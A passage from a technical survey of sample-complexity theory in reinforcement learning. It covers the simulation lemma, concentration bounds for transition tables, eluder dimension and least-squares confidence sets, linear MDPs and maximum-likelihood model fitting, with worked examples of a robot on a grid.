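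The reward difference is at most ε_r. The value Vₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H − h, so the error in the row changes its mean by at most (H − h)ε_P. What remains is an average of the errors at the next layer. Adding these up from the last layer to the first gives

|V̂₁(s) − V₁(s)| ≤ H·ε_r + (H(H − 1)/2)·ε_P,

which is at most H·ε_r + H²·ε_P. A reward error costs ε_r once per layer, hence one factor of H. A dynamics error can send the agent to the wrong state at any of H layers, and each time it can lose all the reward still to come, which is up to H. For the robot with a 20-step episode, the bound is 20ε_r + 190ε_P.

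The square of the horizon is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the robot stands on a charging square that pays 1 at every step, and the model wrongly gives it a probability ε_P per step of falling into a pit that pays nothing. The true value is H, and for small ε_P the model's value is lower by about H²ε_P/2. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a similar pair of environments to show that their sharper bound cannot be improved. They observe that the classical proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε_P of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. With accurate rewards, their bound for a finite horizon is

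H − (1 − (1 − ε_P)^H)/ε_P.

At H = 20 and ε_P = 0.1, this bound is 11.2, compared with 19 for the classical bound. At ε_P = 0.01, the bounds are 1.8 and 1.9, so the correction barely changes a sample size calculated for high accuracy.

The lemma is deterministic and converts given errors in the rewards and rows into a value error. The failure probability δ enters earlier, when the agent estimates those rewards and rows, and the number of layers affects that step only through a logarithm. The lemma's factors of H and H² do not depend on δ.

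### One row of the transition table

To apply the lemma, the agent needs to know how many samples are enough to estimate one row of the transition matrix. Let p be the true distribution of the next state for one state-action pair, and p̂ the observed frequencies in n independent samples. The L1 error Σ |p̂(s′) − p(s′)| is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest value of p̂(B) − p(B) over all sets B of states.

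For a fixed set B, p̂(B) is an average of n zeros and ones. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds p(B) by more than ε/2 by exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^S sets, so the union bound gives

P( L1 error > ε ) ≤ 2^S · exp(−nε²/2).

One side is enough because an underestimate for B is an overestimate for its complement. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, writes the same proof with vectors of S signs, where the positive signs mark the members of B. This is uniform convergence in the sense of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with all subsets of the state space as the events. Solving for n gives

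n ≥ (2/ε²) · ( S log 2 + log(1/δ) ).

On a smaller floor where the robot has S = 100 squares and A = 4 actions, estimating one row with an L1 error of at most 0.1 and δ = 0.05 takes 200 · (69.3 + 3.0) ≈ 14,500 samples. Estimating a single average to the matching accuracy of 0.05 takes 738.

Some of the samples required by the subset-counting bound are unavoidable. If all 100 squares are equally likely to come next, it takes about 6,300 samples to bring even the average L1 error down to 0.1. But a robot that moves one square at a time can reach only nearby squares. If only five squares can follow a given move, the bound needs to count 2⁵ subsets instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and 1,300 samples are enough. The robot does not need to know which five, because it never observes the others and gives them probability zero. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution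 of Discrete Distributions*, derive tighter bounds on the L1 error from a sharper inequality for the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### From one row to the whole table

Dividing δ equally among all SA rows replaces log(1/δ) with log(SA/δ). With 400 rows, each row needs 200 · (69.3 + 9.0) ≈ 15,700 samples, only 8% more than before, and the total is 6.3 million. Adding states increases both the number of rows and the number of subsets per row, so the total is of order S²A/ε², in line with the S²A probabilities in the table.

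An L1 error of 0.1 is much too large for planning over 20 steps. Suppose the rewards are known, each layer has its own transition table, and the robot follows the policy π̂ that is best in its model. Its loss compared with the optimal policy π\* is

V^π\* − V^π̂ = (V^π\* − V̂^π\*) + (V̂^π\* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle difference is at most zero because π̂ is best in the model, and the simulation lemma bounds each of the others. Keeping the loss below ε then requires

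n ≥ ( H²(H − 1)²/(2ε²) ) · ( S log 2 + log(SAH/δ) )

samples per row. To lose at most 1 of a possible 20 units of reward, the robot needs 5.9 million samples for each of 8,000 rows, or 47 billion in total.

### Why accurate rows are unnecessary

An accurate row predicts the mean of every function of the next state, but the robot needs only a few of those means to plan, so most of this effort goes into a guarantee that it does not use.

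For the difference V^π\* − V̂^π\*, errors in the dynamics enter the recursion above only through the sums Σ (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(s′ | s, a) · V\*ₕ₊₁(s′), where V\* is the optimal value function of the true environment. Because V\* does not depend on the data, each sum is the error of an average of numbers between 0 and H − h, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and there is no need to count subsets.

The difference V̂^π̂ − V^π̂ is harder, because the robot chose π̂ using the data. Jamieson warns that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the row error multiplied by V^π̂ is incorrect for this reason. Separate samples for each layer offer a way out. The model's value V̂^π̂ₕ₊₁ depends only on samples from layers after h, so it is independent of the samples that estimate layer h. Rewriting the recursion so that the row error multiplies the model's value makes this difference, too, a sum of errors of ordinary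 averages. There are 2SAH averages in all, and dividing δ among them gives

n ≥ ( H²(H − 1)²/(2ε²) ) · log(4SAH/δ).

This requirement differs from the earlier one only in its second factor, which no longer includes the term S log 2. The two arguments compare as follows for A = 4, H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| States | Per row, all rows accurate | Total | Per row, relevant averages only | Total |
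|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 million | 47 billion | 965,000 | 7.7 billion |
| 10,000 | 502 million | 400 trillion | 1.3 million | 1.0 trillion |

The saving is a factor of 6 with 100 states and nearly 400 with 10,000. With enough states, the agent can plan well from a model whose L1 error is close to the maximum. Suppose a million next states are equally likely and the agent draws 1,000 samples. Its estimated row gives probability zero to at least 999,000 states, so the L1 error is at least 1.998 out of a maximum of 2. Yet for any one function fixed in advance, with values between 0 and 1, the estimated mean is within 0.043 of the true mean with probability 0.95.

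The S²A samples make the model accurate for every policy and every reward function with values in the assumed range, including rewards specified after data collection ends. The smaller sample supports only the planning problem for which the agent collected it. For K reward functions fixed in advance, a further union bound adds only log K to the logarithm.

### How the linear bounds arrived

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng credit a 1999 paper by Kearns and Singh with first combining the value recursion with uniform convergence. That paper had a bound of order SA for an agent with a simulator, according to the timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*. For an agent that must explore, the same timeline lists Sham Kakade's S²A analysis in 2003 and a bound of order SA in 2006. The 2006 bound is for delayed Q-learning, which learns values without a model,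 and it suggested that the extra factor of S in the 2003 analysis came from learning a table with S²A entries.

Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, showed that it was not. Their algorithm Mormax learns a model, and the number of steps at which its policy is more than ε below optimal is at most of order

SA·V_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

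apart from logarithms. Here γ is a discount factor, by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon, and V_max is an upper bound on the values. The best earlier bound for a model-based algorithm was S²A·V_max³/((1 − γ)³ε³).

Mormax collects samples for each state-action pair in fresh batches and updates the model only when an estimated value falls significantly. The value function at the start of a batch may depend on all earlier data but not on the batch itself, so an average over the batch is accurate for that function. Each update lowers a value that starts at V_max and cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of updates. The union bound therefore covers only the value functions that arise during learning, instead of every possible one.

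The dependence on the horizon could also improve. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation of order H at each of H layers, so the errors add up to H²/√n. But the total reward of an episode is at most H, so its variance is at most H², and the layers' contributions to that variance sum to at most H². Their standard deviations then sum to at most H^1.5, which reduces the number of samples needed per row from H⁴/ε² to H³/ε².

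Azar, Munos and Kappen applied this variance argument to discounted problems in 2013. They proved, as Agarwal and colleagues report, that SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples from a simulator are enough to estimate the optimal values, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lists their guarantee for the resulting policy as valid only for ε up to 1/√((1 − γ)S), which corresponds to at least S²A/(1 − γ)² samples. The rate linear in S was thus proved for policies only when there was enough data to estimate the whole transition table.

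Li and colleagues extended the rate to every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value. Because all steps of a discounted problem share one transition table, they could not use the independence between layers, so they analysed an auxiliary process in which one state-action pair leads back to itself forever. The values in that process do not depend on the samples for that pair, and they stay close to the values of interest. One of their two algorithms adds small random amounts to the rewards, which separates the best policy in the model from policies with nearly the same value.

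With a finite horizon and separate tables for each layer, ordinary planning in the estimated model is enough. Li and colleagues prove that a total of SAH⁴/ε² samples suffices for every ε up to H, ignoring logarithms, and describe this total as the smallest possible. For 100 states, four actions, H = 20 and ε = 1, it is 64 million before constants and logarithms. Agarwal and colleagues state a total of SAH³/ε² for the same setting, without proof. The variance calculation above supports H⁴, because each of the SAH rows needs H³/ε² samples.

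### Covering the state space

Even a bound linear in S is useless when the states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. Kakade and colleagues replaced the number of states with the size of a cover. They assume a distance between state-action pairs such that m samples from pairs within α of (s, a) are enough to predict the next state at (s, a) with L1 error at most α and the reward with error at most α. Their algorithm, metric-E³, treats a pair as known once it has m samples from pairs within α of it.

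Let N(α) be the size of the largest α-cover from which no member can be removed. The agent meets at most m·N(α) unknown pairs. For m = 1 the reason is that each unknown pair lies more than α from every earlier one, so the unknown pairs form a packing. The number of actions before the algorithm stops is at most

m·N(α) · ( 1 + H log(1/δ)/(ε − α(H + 1)) ),

where ε now refers to average reward per step and must exceed α(H + 1).

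Using the largest such cover instead of the smallest matters because the distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality. In one of their examples, an agent with a camera can predict what happens at any place it has seen, so two places count as close if there is a line of sight between them. In a hall with twelve corridors, all visible from the centre but not from one another, the central point alone covers the whole building. But an agent that appears at the end of each corridor in turn still meets twelve unknown places.

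Covering states requires many more samples than covering functions, because the sample size grows in proportion to N(α) for states but only with log N(γ) for functions. If a state consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any of those numbers, a cover at radius 0.1 needs 5⁶ = 15,625 patches. At radius 0.01 it needs 50⁶, about 16 billion, and the agent must collect samples near every patch that it needs to know. For the linear reward model with 20 features, a radius ten times smaller raises the bound on log N(γ) only from 115 to 161.

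The difference arises because a sample from one patch gives no information about a distant patch, whereas a sample of a linear reward helps to test every candidate function at once. Counting patches is a special case of counting functions. If a reward function can take any of ten values on each of 15,625 patches, independently of the others, the class has 10^15,625 members, and the logarithm of this number is again proportional to the number of patches. Using a smaller class reduces the sample size by assuming a relationship between distant states, so the guarantee depends on that assumption being right. Kakade and colleagues need only local regularity, but they also assume that a planner for the original large state space is available, since their cover does not make planning easier.

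## Data gathered by the learner: least squares and the eluder dimension, 2013 to 2026

When a robot gathers its own data, the rewards it has already seen affect which samples it collects later. Suppose it tries a new move whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It never tries the move again if the first reward is 0, and tries it exactly once more if the first reward is 1. The average reward it records is 0 with probability ½, 0.5 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¼. The expected average is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case, because the number of samples depends on their values.

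The sum of the errors has mean zero, although their average does not. Each error (the reward minus 0.5) is ½ or −½, and the sum is −½, 0 or 1 with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The robot decides whether to sample again before it sees the next reward, so the next error has mean zero whatever the robot decides. A running sum with this property is a martingale, and inequalities for martingales, such as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, hold however the agent chooses its data, as long as each choice depends only on past data.

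### A confidence set for least squares

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, used a martingale to bound the error of least squares for any class of bounded functions. At step t the agent chooses an input xₜ, such as a state-action pair, and observes yₜ = f\*(xₜ) + ηₜ. The noise ηₜ has mean zero given the past and is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning E[exp(ληₜ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Rewards in an interval of length B satisfy this with σ = B/2.

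Let Lₜ(f) be the total squared error of f on the data before step t. Fix a candidate f and write Dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ). On sample i, the loss of f\* minus the loss of f is 2Dᵢηᵢ − Dᵢ². Dividing this by 4σ² and taking the exponential gives a quantity whose mean, given the past, is at most exp(−Dᵢ²/(8σ²)). It follows that

Mₜ = exp( [ Lₜ(f\*) − Lₜ(f) + ½ Σ Dᵢ² ] / (4σ²) )

starts at 1 and never increases on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, at every step t,

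½ Σ Dᵢ² ≤ Lₜ(f) − Lₜ(f\*) + 4σ² log(1/δ).

For a class of N candidates, the union bound replaces 1/δ with N/δ. The least-squares estimate f̂ satisfies Lₜ(f̂) ≤ Lₜ(f\*), so its total squared distance from the truth on past inputs is at most 8σ² log(N/δ). Ville's inequality covers all time steps at once, so a second union bound over them is unnecessary.

An infinite class needs a cover in sup distance at some radius γ. If no prediction exceeds C in absolute value, the squared radius becomes

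βₜ = 8σ² log(N(γ)/δ) + 2γt · ( 8C + √(8σ² log(4t²/δ)) ).

The second term accounts for the error from replacing each function with its nearest centre. This error depends on the noise, since a small change in a prediction changes the squared loss more when the observation is far from the prediction. Bounding the noise raises the total failure probability to 2δ. The confidence set at step t contains every f in the class with Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))² ≤ βₜ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it contains f\* at every step. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extended the proof to functions with several outputs, so it also covers a dynamics model that predicts the next state as a list of numbers.

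For the reward model with 20 features and rewards in [−1, 1], σ = C = 1. After 100,000 steps, with γ = 1/100,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the squared radius is about 2,030, so the mean squared distance from the truth on past inputs is at most about 0.020. The confidence set bounds the error only on those past inputs. The Bernstein argument required about 800,000 independent samples for the same figure, but it bounded the error on new inputs from the same distribution.

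### A good fit and a bad next step

Russo and Van Roy give an example in which this difference is as large as it can be. Suppose that exactly one of the robot's 250 squares has a charging station, which gives a reward of 1, and all other squares give 0. There are 250 candidate reward functions, one for each possible location of the station. If squares arrive at random, predicting 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of 1/250 from the start. But to collect the reward, the robot must find the station, and each empty square it visits rules out only one candidate. Without noise, it needs about 125 visits on average.

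The VC dimension of this class is 1 and the logarithm of its size is 5.5, so neither number reflects the cost of the search. What matters is how much past observations restrict the value at a new point. Russo and Van Roy say that a point x is ε-dependent on x₁, …, xₙ if every two functions f and g in the class with

Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ≤ ε²

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of the earlier points. The eluder dimension E(ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some scale ε′ ≥ ε, each point is ε′-independent of the points before it. The name comes from an imagined opponent, the eluder, who tries to show the agent poorly understood actions for as long as possible. In the charging-station example the eluder dimension is 249 for every ε below 1: after 248 empty squares, two candidates remain and they disagree about the next square.

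### From confidence sets to total loss

Let the width wₜ be the largest difference at xₜ between two functions in the confidence set. An agent's prediction can be far off only at a point where the width is large, and the eluder dimension limits how often the agent encounters such points.

To see this, take the points with width above ε in order and sort them into K groups. Put each point into a group of whose members it is ε-independent. No group can hold more than E(ε) points, so after at most K·E(ε) points one arrives that is ε-dependent on all K groups. Its width exceeds ε, so two functions in the confidence set differ by more than ε there. By the definition of dependence, their squared differences sum to more than ε² on each group, and to more than Kε² in total. But both functions lie within √β of f̂ on past data, so the total is at most 4β. Hence K < 4β/ε², and the number of steps with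 width above ε is at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · E(ε).

Sorting the widths by size turns this count into a bound on their sum. Over T steps, with functions that range over an interval of length B,

Σ wₜ ≤ 1 + B·E(1/T) + 4√( E(1/T) · β · T ).

The sum of widths bounds the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses compared with always choosing the best action. An optimistic agent picks the action with the highest value under any function in its confidence set. If the set contains the true function, this value is at least the best true reward, so the agent loses at most wₜ at step t. The regret bound therefore depends on both the covering number of the class, through β, and its eluder dimension.

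For the reward model with 20 features, this bound becomes informative only after about 23 million steps, when it falls below 2 per step, the most any agent can lose. In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári proved an inequality for linear functions that bounds the error in each direction of feature space according to the amount of data in that direction, without using a cover. The corresponding bound becomes informative after about 63,000 steps.

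Even the specialised confidence sets are loose in practice. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear problem with 10 features and 100 actions over 1,000 steps. The optimistic algorithm based on the 2011 inequality had an average regret of 339.7. Posterior sampling, which draws a reward function at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true, averaged 97.5. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for posterior sampling uses the same confidence sets, but only in the proof. The algorithm never computes them, so their size does not affect its actual regret.

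### The size of the eluder dimension

If the inputs come from a finite set, the eluder dimension is at most the number of inputs, because a repeated input always depends on its earlier occurrence. For linear functions, the bound comes from tracking the growth of a determinant. Let φᵢ be the d-dimensional feature vector of the i-th point, let all feature and parameter vectors have length at most 1, and define V = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + (ε²/4)·I. If a new point φ is ε-independent of the earlier ones, the definition implies φᵀV⁻¹φ > ½, so adding φ multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1.5. But the determinant after m points is at most (ε²/4 + m/d)^d, so m can be at most of order d log(1/ε). With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 700 points.

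Generalized linear functions have the form g(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩) for an increasing function g. If r is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest slope of g, the bound on the eluder dimension grows by a factor of r².

| Class | Log covering number | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One reward among n squares | log n | n − 1 |
| Any functions on n inputs | n log(1/γ) | n |
| Linear, d features | d log(1/γ) | d log(1/ε) |
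| Quadratic, d features | d² log(1/γ) | d² log(1/ε) |
| Generalized linear, d features | d log(1/γ) | r²d log(r/ε) |

Apart from the first row, the entries are upper bounds that omit constants. The original bounds for the linear and generalized linear classes left out the length of the feature vectors inside the logarithm. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) corrects this without changing the dependence on d or r.

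The factor r² can be enormous. The logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, has slope ¼ at a score of 0 and about e^(−S) at a score of S. For S = 5, r is about 38 and r² is about 1,400. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that some exponential growth in S is real and not a weakness of the proof. For logistic models, they construct problems whose eluder dimension, measured on expected excess losses, is at least

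((d − 1)/(4b)) · exp(b/4300),

where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down. The constant makes this a statement about very large problems, since b must increase by about 3,000 for the exponential factor to double.

Their remedy is a localised eluder dimension, defined only over functions with small excess loss. For logistic models this is again of order d log(1/ε), up to a logarithm of S. This gives lower regret when the best action rarely succeeds or rarely fails. Over n rounds, the leading term of their regret bound is of order √(n·c·d·β), up to logarithms, where c is the average cost of the best action and β is the confidence radius for the logistic loss. A factor of e^S remains only in a term that grows with log n. At S = 10 that factor is about 22,000, so the improvement matters only in long runs. The same method gives a bound of this type for finite-horizon reinforcement learning.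 It requires a loss based on likelihood, because squared loss cannot give regret that shrinks with c.

### A reward term and a dynamics term

In a bandit problem, such as the charging-station search, an action affects only the immediate reward. Osband and Van Roy applied confidence sets and the eluder dimension to Markov decision processes, with one class R for rewards and another class P for dynamics. Their algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, draws a complete model from the posterior distribution at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that model.

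The loss in an episode splits into two differences: the optimal value in the true environment minus the optimal value in the sampled model, and the value of the chosen policy in the sampled model minus its true value. The first difference has mean zero, because, given the data, the sampled model and the true environment have the same distribution. The second is the subject of the simulation lemma, which writes it as a sum of reward errors and dynamics errors along the path that the agent actually takes. The widths of the two confidence sets bound these errors. With δ = 1/(8T), the cases where a confidence set misses the truth add only a constant. The resulting expected regret over T steps is, apart from logarithms and lower-order terms,

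σ_R·√( d_K(R)·d_E(R)·T ) + K\*·σ_P·√( d_K(P)·d_E(P)·T ).

Here d_E is the eluder dimension at scale 1/T, and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, the limiting ratio of log N(γ) to log(1/γ) as γ shrinks. For most parametric classes, d_K is at most the number of parameters. Rewards and next states have noise levels σ_R and σ_P, respectively. The constant K\* is the largest change in expected future value per unit change in the mean of the next state, averaged over the prior.

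Suppose the robot's reward is linear in 20 features, and its next state is a list of six numbers, each linear in the same features. Both dimensions are then about 20 for the reward and 120 for the dynamics. With equal noise, the reward term is of order 20√T and the dynamics term is of order 120K\*√T. Osband and Van Roy expect the dynamics term to dominate in most problems, but the reward term can be larger when the reward is complicated and the environment is simple.

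The general bound is loose when data about one input are no help in predicting the others. For a table of 1,000 rewards, both dimensions are 1,000 and the reward term is of order 1,000√T. Russo and Van Roy's direct bound for 1,000 separate actions is of order √(1,000·T), ignoring logarithms, or about 32 times smaller. The Osband–Van Roy guarantee is also an average over environments drawn from the prior, so it need not hold for any particular environment. Osband and Van Roy outline an optimistic version that avoids this restriction, but describe it as computationally intractable even with an approximate planner.

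### Fitting values instead of next states

A dynamics model can predict details of the next state that make no difference to the reward. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, fit only what the planner uses. At the start of episode k, the agent computes value functions Vₕ,ₖ from its current model. After each transition from (s, a) to s′ at layer h, it records the number Vₕ₊₁,ₖ(s′). It then chooses the model P that minimises the sum of

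( Σ_{z} P(z | s, a)·Vₕ₊₁,ₖ(z) − Vₕ₊₁,ₖ(s′) )²

over all recorded transitions. This is ordinary regression on a single number, even if the state is a camera image. The agent plans optimistically with the models in its confidence set, and the rewards are known.

The targets change between episodes, but the martingale argument still holds because the agent computes Vₕ₊₁,ₖ before episode k begins and never revises the targets it has recorded. Given the past, each target therefore has the mean that the true model predicts. The proof treats the value function as part of the input, so the class to cover contains functions of s, a and V, one for each candidate model. Since targets lie in an interval of length H, σ = H/2, and the leading term 8σ² log N in the squared radius becomes 2H² log N. The regret bound also depends on the eluder dimension of the same class.

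For linear mixtures, in which the true transition probabilities are an unknown weighted sum of d known models, the regret over K episodes is at most of order d√(H³K), up to logarithmic factors. Ayoub and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H√(dK), which is smaller by a factor of √(dH). It applies to every algorithm, including those that fit next states. They conjecture that predicting observations well brings little or no benefit in the worst case.

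Their experiments compare the two approaches on RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states in which the agent must repeatedly swim against a current to reach a large reward. With optimistic planning, value targets led to lower regret than next-state targets, and 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the other methods to find a good policy. When the agents explored by occasionally acting at random instead, value targets did worse than next-state targets. DeepMind's MuZero, which trains its model on similar targets, plays Go, chess and Atari games well without optimistic exploration, so the need for optimism depends on the environment. RiverSwim is a very small test. Also, as in finite state spaces, data that suffice for one set of value functions may not suffice if the rewards change.

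### Covering the value functions that the algorithm can produce

Many algorithms do revise old targets. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses one that works backwards through the layers in each episode. At layer h, it fits a linear function of d known features to r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) on all past transitions, where Vₕ₊₁ is the value function it has just computed. The paper assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which both the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in these features. Every policy's state-action values are then linear in them too.

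The algorithm fitted Vₕ₊₁ to data collected at the same states s′ that now appear in the regression. An unusual run of next states can influence Vₕ₊₁, so the error Vₕ₊₁(s′) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] no longer has mean zero. With a simulator, drawing separate samples for each layer removed this dependence. An episode doesn't provide separate samples, because the next state at layer h is also the starting state of the sample for layer h + 1.

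Jin and colleagues therefore prove that the errors are small for every value function that the algorithm could produce. The 2011 martingale inequality bounds the error for one fixed function, and a union bound over a cover of the possible value functions extends this to all of them, including the one that depends on the data. This cover consists of possible regression targets, whereas the covers above consist of candidate models. The argument also does not require an accurate model of the full dynamics. In a linear Markov decision process with infinitely many states, the transition probabilities can have infinitely many free parameters, and no finite sample can guarantee a small total variation error.

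If each value function were only a maximum of linear functions, its d weights would determine it and the log covering number would be of order d. But the algorithm also adds an exploration bonus, which raises the value of poorly explored actions:

V(s) = min{ maxₐ [ ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ + b√( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ) ], H }.

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over past data plus λI, so the bonus is large in directions with little data. To describe V, one must now specify a d × d matrix A = b²Λ⁻¹ as well as the weights w. Changing A to A′ changes the bonus by at most the square root of the distance between the matrices, because |√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|. A cover of the value functions at radius γ therefore needs a cover of the matrices at radius γ²/4. If w has length at most W and b is at most b₀, the volume bound gives

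log N(γ) ≤ d·log(1 + 4W/γ) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·b₀²/(λγ²)).

With d = 20, γ = 0.1, λ = 1, W = 50,000 and b₀ = 400, the weights contribute about 290 and the matrix about 8,070. The matrix is symmetric, so counting only its distinct entries would roughly halve its contribution, which would still be of order d².

The larger cover raises the bonus multiplier b to order H√(log N), which is dH instead of √d·H. The resulting regret bound over T = HK steps is of order √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms, and includes a factor of √d from the cover. If the true dynamics and rewards are only within ζ of linear, the bound has a further term of order ζdHT, which more data does not reduce per step.

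### Removing the extra dimension factor

Later algorithms removed this √d from the leading term. Like the linear bounds for finite state spaces, they use the fact that the optimal value function V\* is fixed, so the error of its estimated mean can be bounded without a cover. A cover is needed only for the difference between the computed value function and V\*, and the variance of that difference shrinks as the agent learns. The cover therefore increases only a term that matters less in long runs.

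Zhao, He and Gu (2023), in *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, compare regret rates when the total reward of an episode is at most 1. In linear problems, the regret falls from d^1.5·H√K for the algorithm of Jin and colleagues to d√(HK), a factor of 20 when d = H = 20. For a general class of value functions, Zhao and colleagues prove a rate of √(E·log N·HK), where E is a version of the eluder dimension. Their algorithm gives less weight to high-variance samples in its regression, and it takes the minimum over earlier value estimates so that the estimates never increase. Because each update enlarges the class to be covered, the algorithm changes its policy only about E·H times, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of after every episode.

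For general classes, the size of the bonus cover is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that the class of possible bonuses has a finite covering number, separate from the cover of the function class. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) still makes the same assumption. Papers on linear problems also still use the older proof. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same square-root inequality to cover value functions with a bonus matrix. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) obtain a regret bound with a factor of √(d³H³K) for games between several agents. The better rate depends on additional techniques that an algorithm for a new setting may not have.

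### Nonlinear systems without an eluder dimension

The eluder dimension is hard to calculate for most nonlinear classes. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025) avoid it by changing how the agent explores. They study a system that never resets. Its next state is f(x, u) plus Gaussian noise, where x is the current state, u is a control input with d_u components, and f belongs to a known class.

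At every M-th step, the agent draws a model at random, giving exponentially less probability to models with larger past prediction errors. It follows a policy designed for that model and adds random noise to its inputs. The noise shrinks over time, so the cost of exploration falls as the agent identifies the system. For a bounded class of functions and any chosen accuracy ε, the expected regret is at most of order

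N·ε² + d_u·( ln m(ε) + ln N )/ε².

N is now the number of time steps, and m(ε) is the packing number of the class at radius ε. The first term is the loss from acting on a model within ε of the truth, and the second is the loss from finding such a model.

For a class with p parameters, ln m(ε) is about p·ln(1/ε), and a suitable ε gives regret of order √(d_u·p·N), up to logarithmic factors. Muehlebach and colleagues prove this rate with a separate algorithm that samples the parameters directly. For a finite class of m models, the regret is only of order d_u(ln m + ln N)/Δ, where Δ measures how easily the noise separates the true model from the others.

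The rate for functions with bounded slope is less certain. For a system with D state and input components in total, ln m(ε) grows like (1/ε)^D, and Muehlebach and colleagues give a regret of roughly N^(D/(D+2)). Minimising their stated bound over ε gives a larger rate, N^((D+2)/(D+4)). With one state component and one input, the first rate is √N and the second is N^(2/3). Both rates are sublinear, so the average regret per step tends to zero, but with six state components and two inputs even the smaller rate is N^0.8.

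An assumption called persistence of excitation replaces the eluder dimension. It requires that, whichever candidate policy the agent follows, small random inputs make every sufficiently wrong model predict measurably worse than the true model within M steps. Many linear systems satisfy this because a random push gives some information about every parameter. The robot searching for a charging station would not satisfy the analogous condition for rewards, because small random movements near its current square give no information about a station at the other end of the floor. The constants can also be large, since the bound for finite classes contains a factor that grows exponentially with M.

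## Learning the whole transition distribution by maximum likelihood, 2018 to 2026

Least squares estimates the mean of the next state, which can mislead a planner. Suppose a robot that drives straight at a pillar slides past it on the left or the right with equal probability. The mean of its next position is the pillar itself, where the robot never ends up. Value-targeted regression avoids this problem by fitting only the averages used in the current plan, but those averages change with the reward function, whereas a model of the whole distribution of the next state works for any reward.

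The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood. Each candidate f assigns a probability (or density) f(x, y) to the next state y after state-action pair x. The estimate f̂ is the candidate with the largest total log-likelihood, Σ log f(xᵢ, yᵢ). This is ERM with the log loss, −log f(x, y).

### Why log loss needs its own treatment

The covering argument for squared loss required the loss to lie between 0 and B and to change with the prediction at a slope of at most K. Log loss meets neither condition. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in a thousand. One model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a slip and another assigns 0, so their predictions differ by at most 0.001. At the first slip, the first model's log loss is 6.9 and the second's is infinite. A small loss at a centre of the cover therefore does not bound the loss of nearby models.

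Both conditions hold again, with B = log(1/p) and K = 1/p, if every candidate gives every outcome a probability of at least p. For densities, the corresponding assumption is that the ratio of the true density to each candidate density is bounded. Kaji (2026) points out in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* that even normal distributions with different means violate this assumption, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails.

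Proofs about maximum likelihood often measure error by the squared Hellinger distance instead:

H²(p, q) = Σ (√p − √q)².

Some authors halve H². As defined above, H² is at least the square of the total variation distance and at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected gap in log loss. In the slipping example, H² between the true distribution and the model that gives slips zero probability is about 0.001, while the divergence is infinite. Kaji proves that the divergence is at most 3H² plus the expected log ratio over outcomes that are more than four times as likely under the true distribution as under the model. Bounding H² directly avoids having to control that extra term.

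### Brackets

A bracket [l, u] is the set of all functions f with l ≤ f ≤ u at every point, and its width is the distance between l and u. The bracketing number N(ε) of a function class is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε that together contain the class. The bracketing number is generally at least as large as the covering number. Sara van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000) is the standard reference for using bracketing numbers with maximum likelihood.

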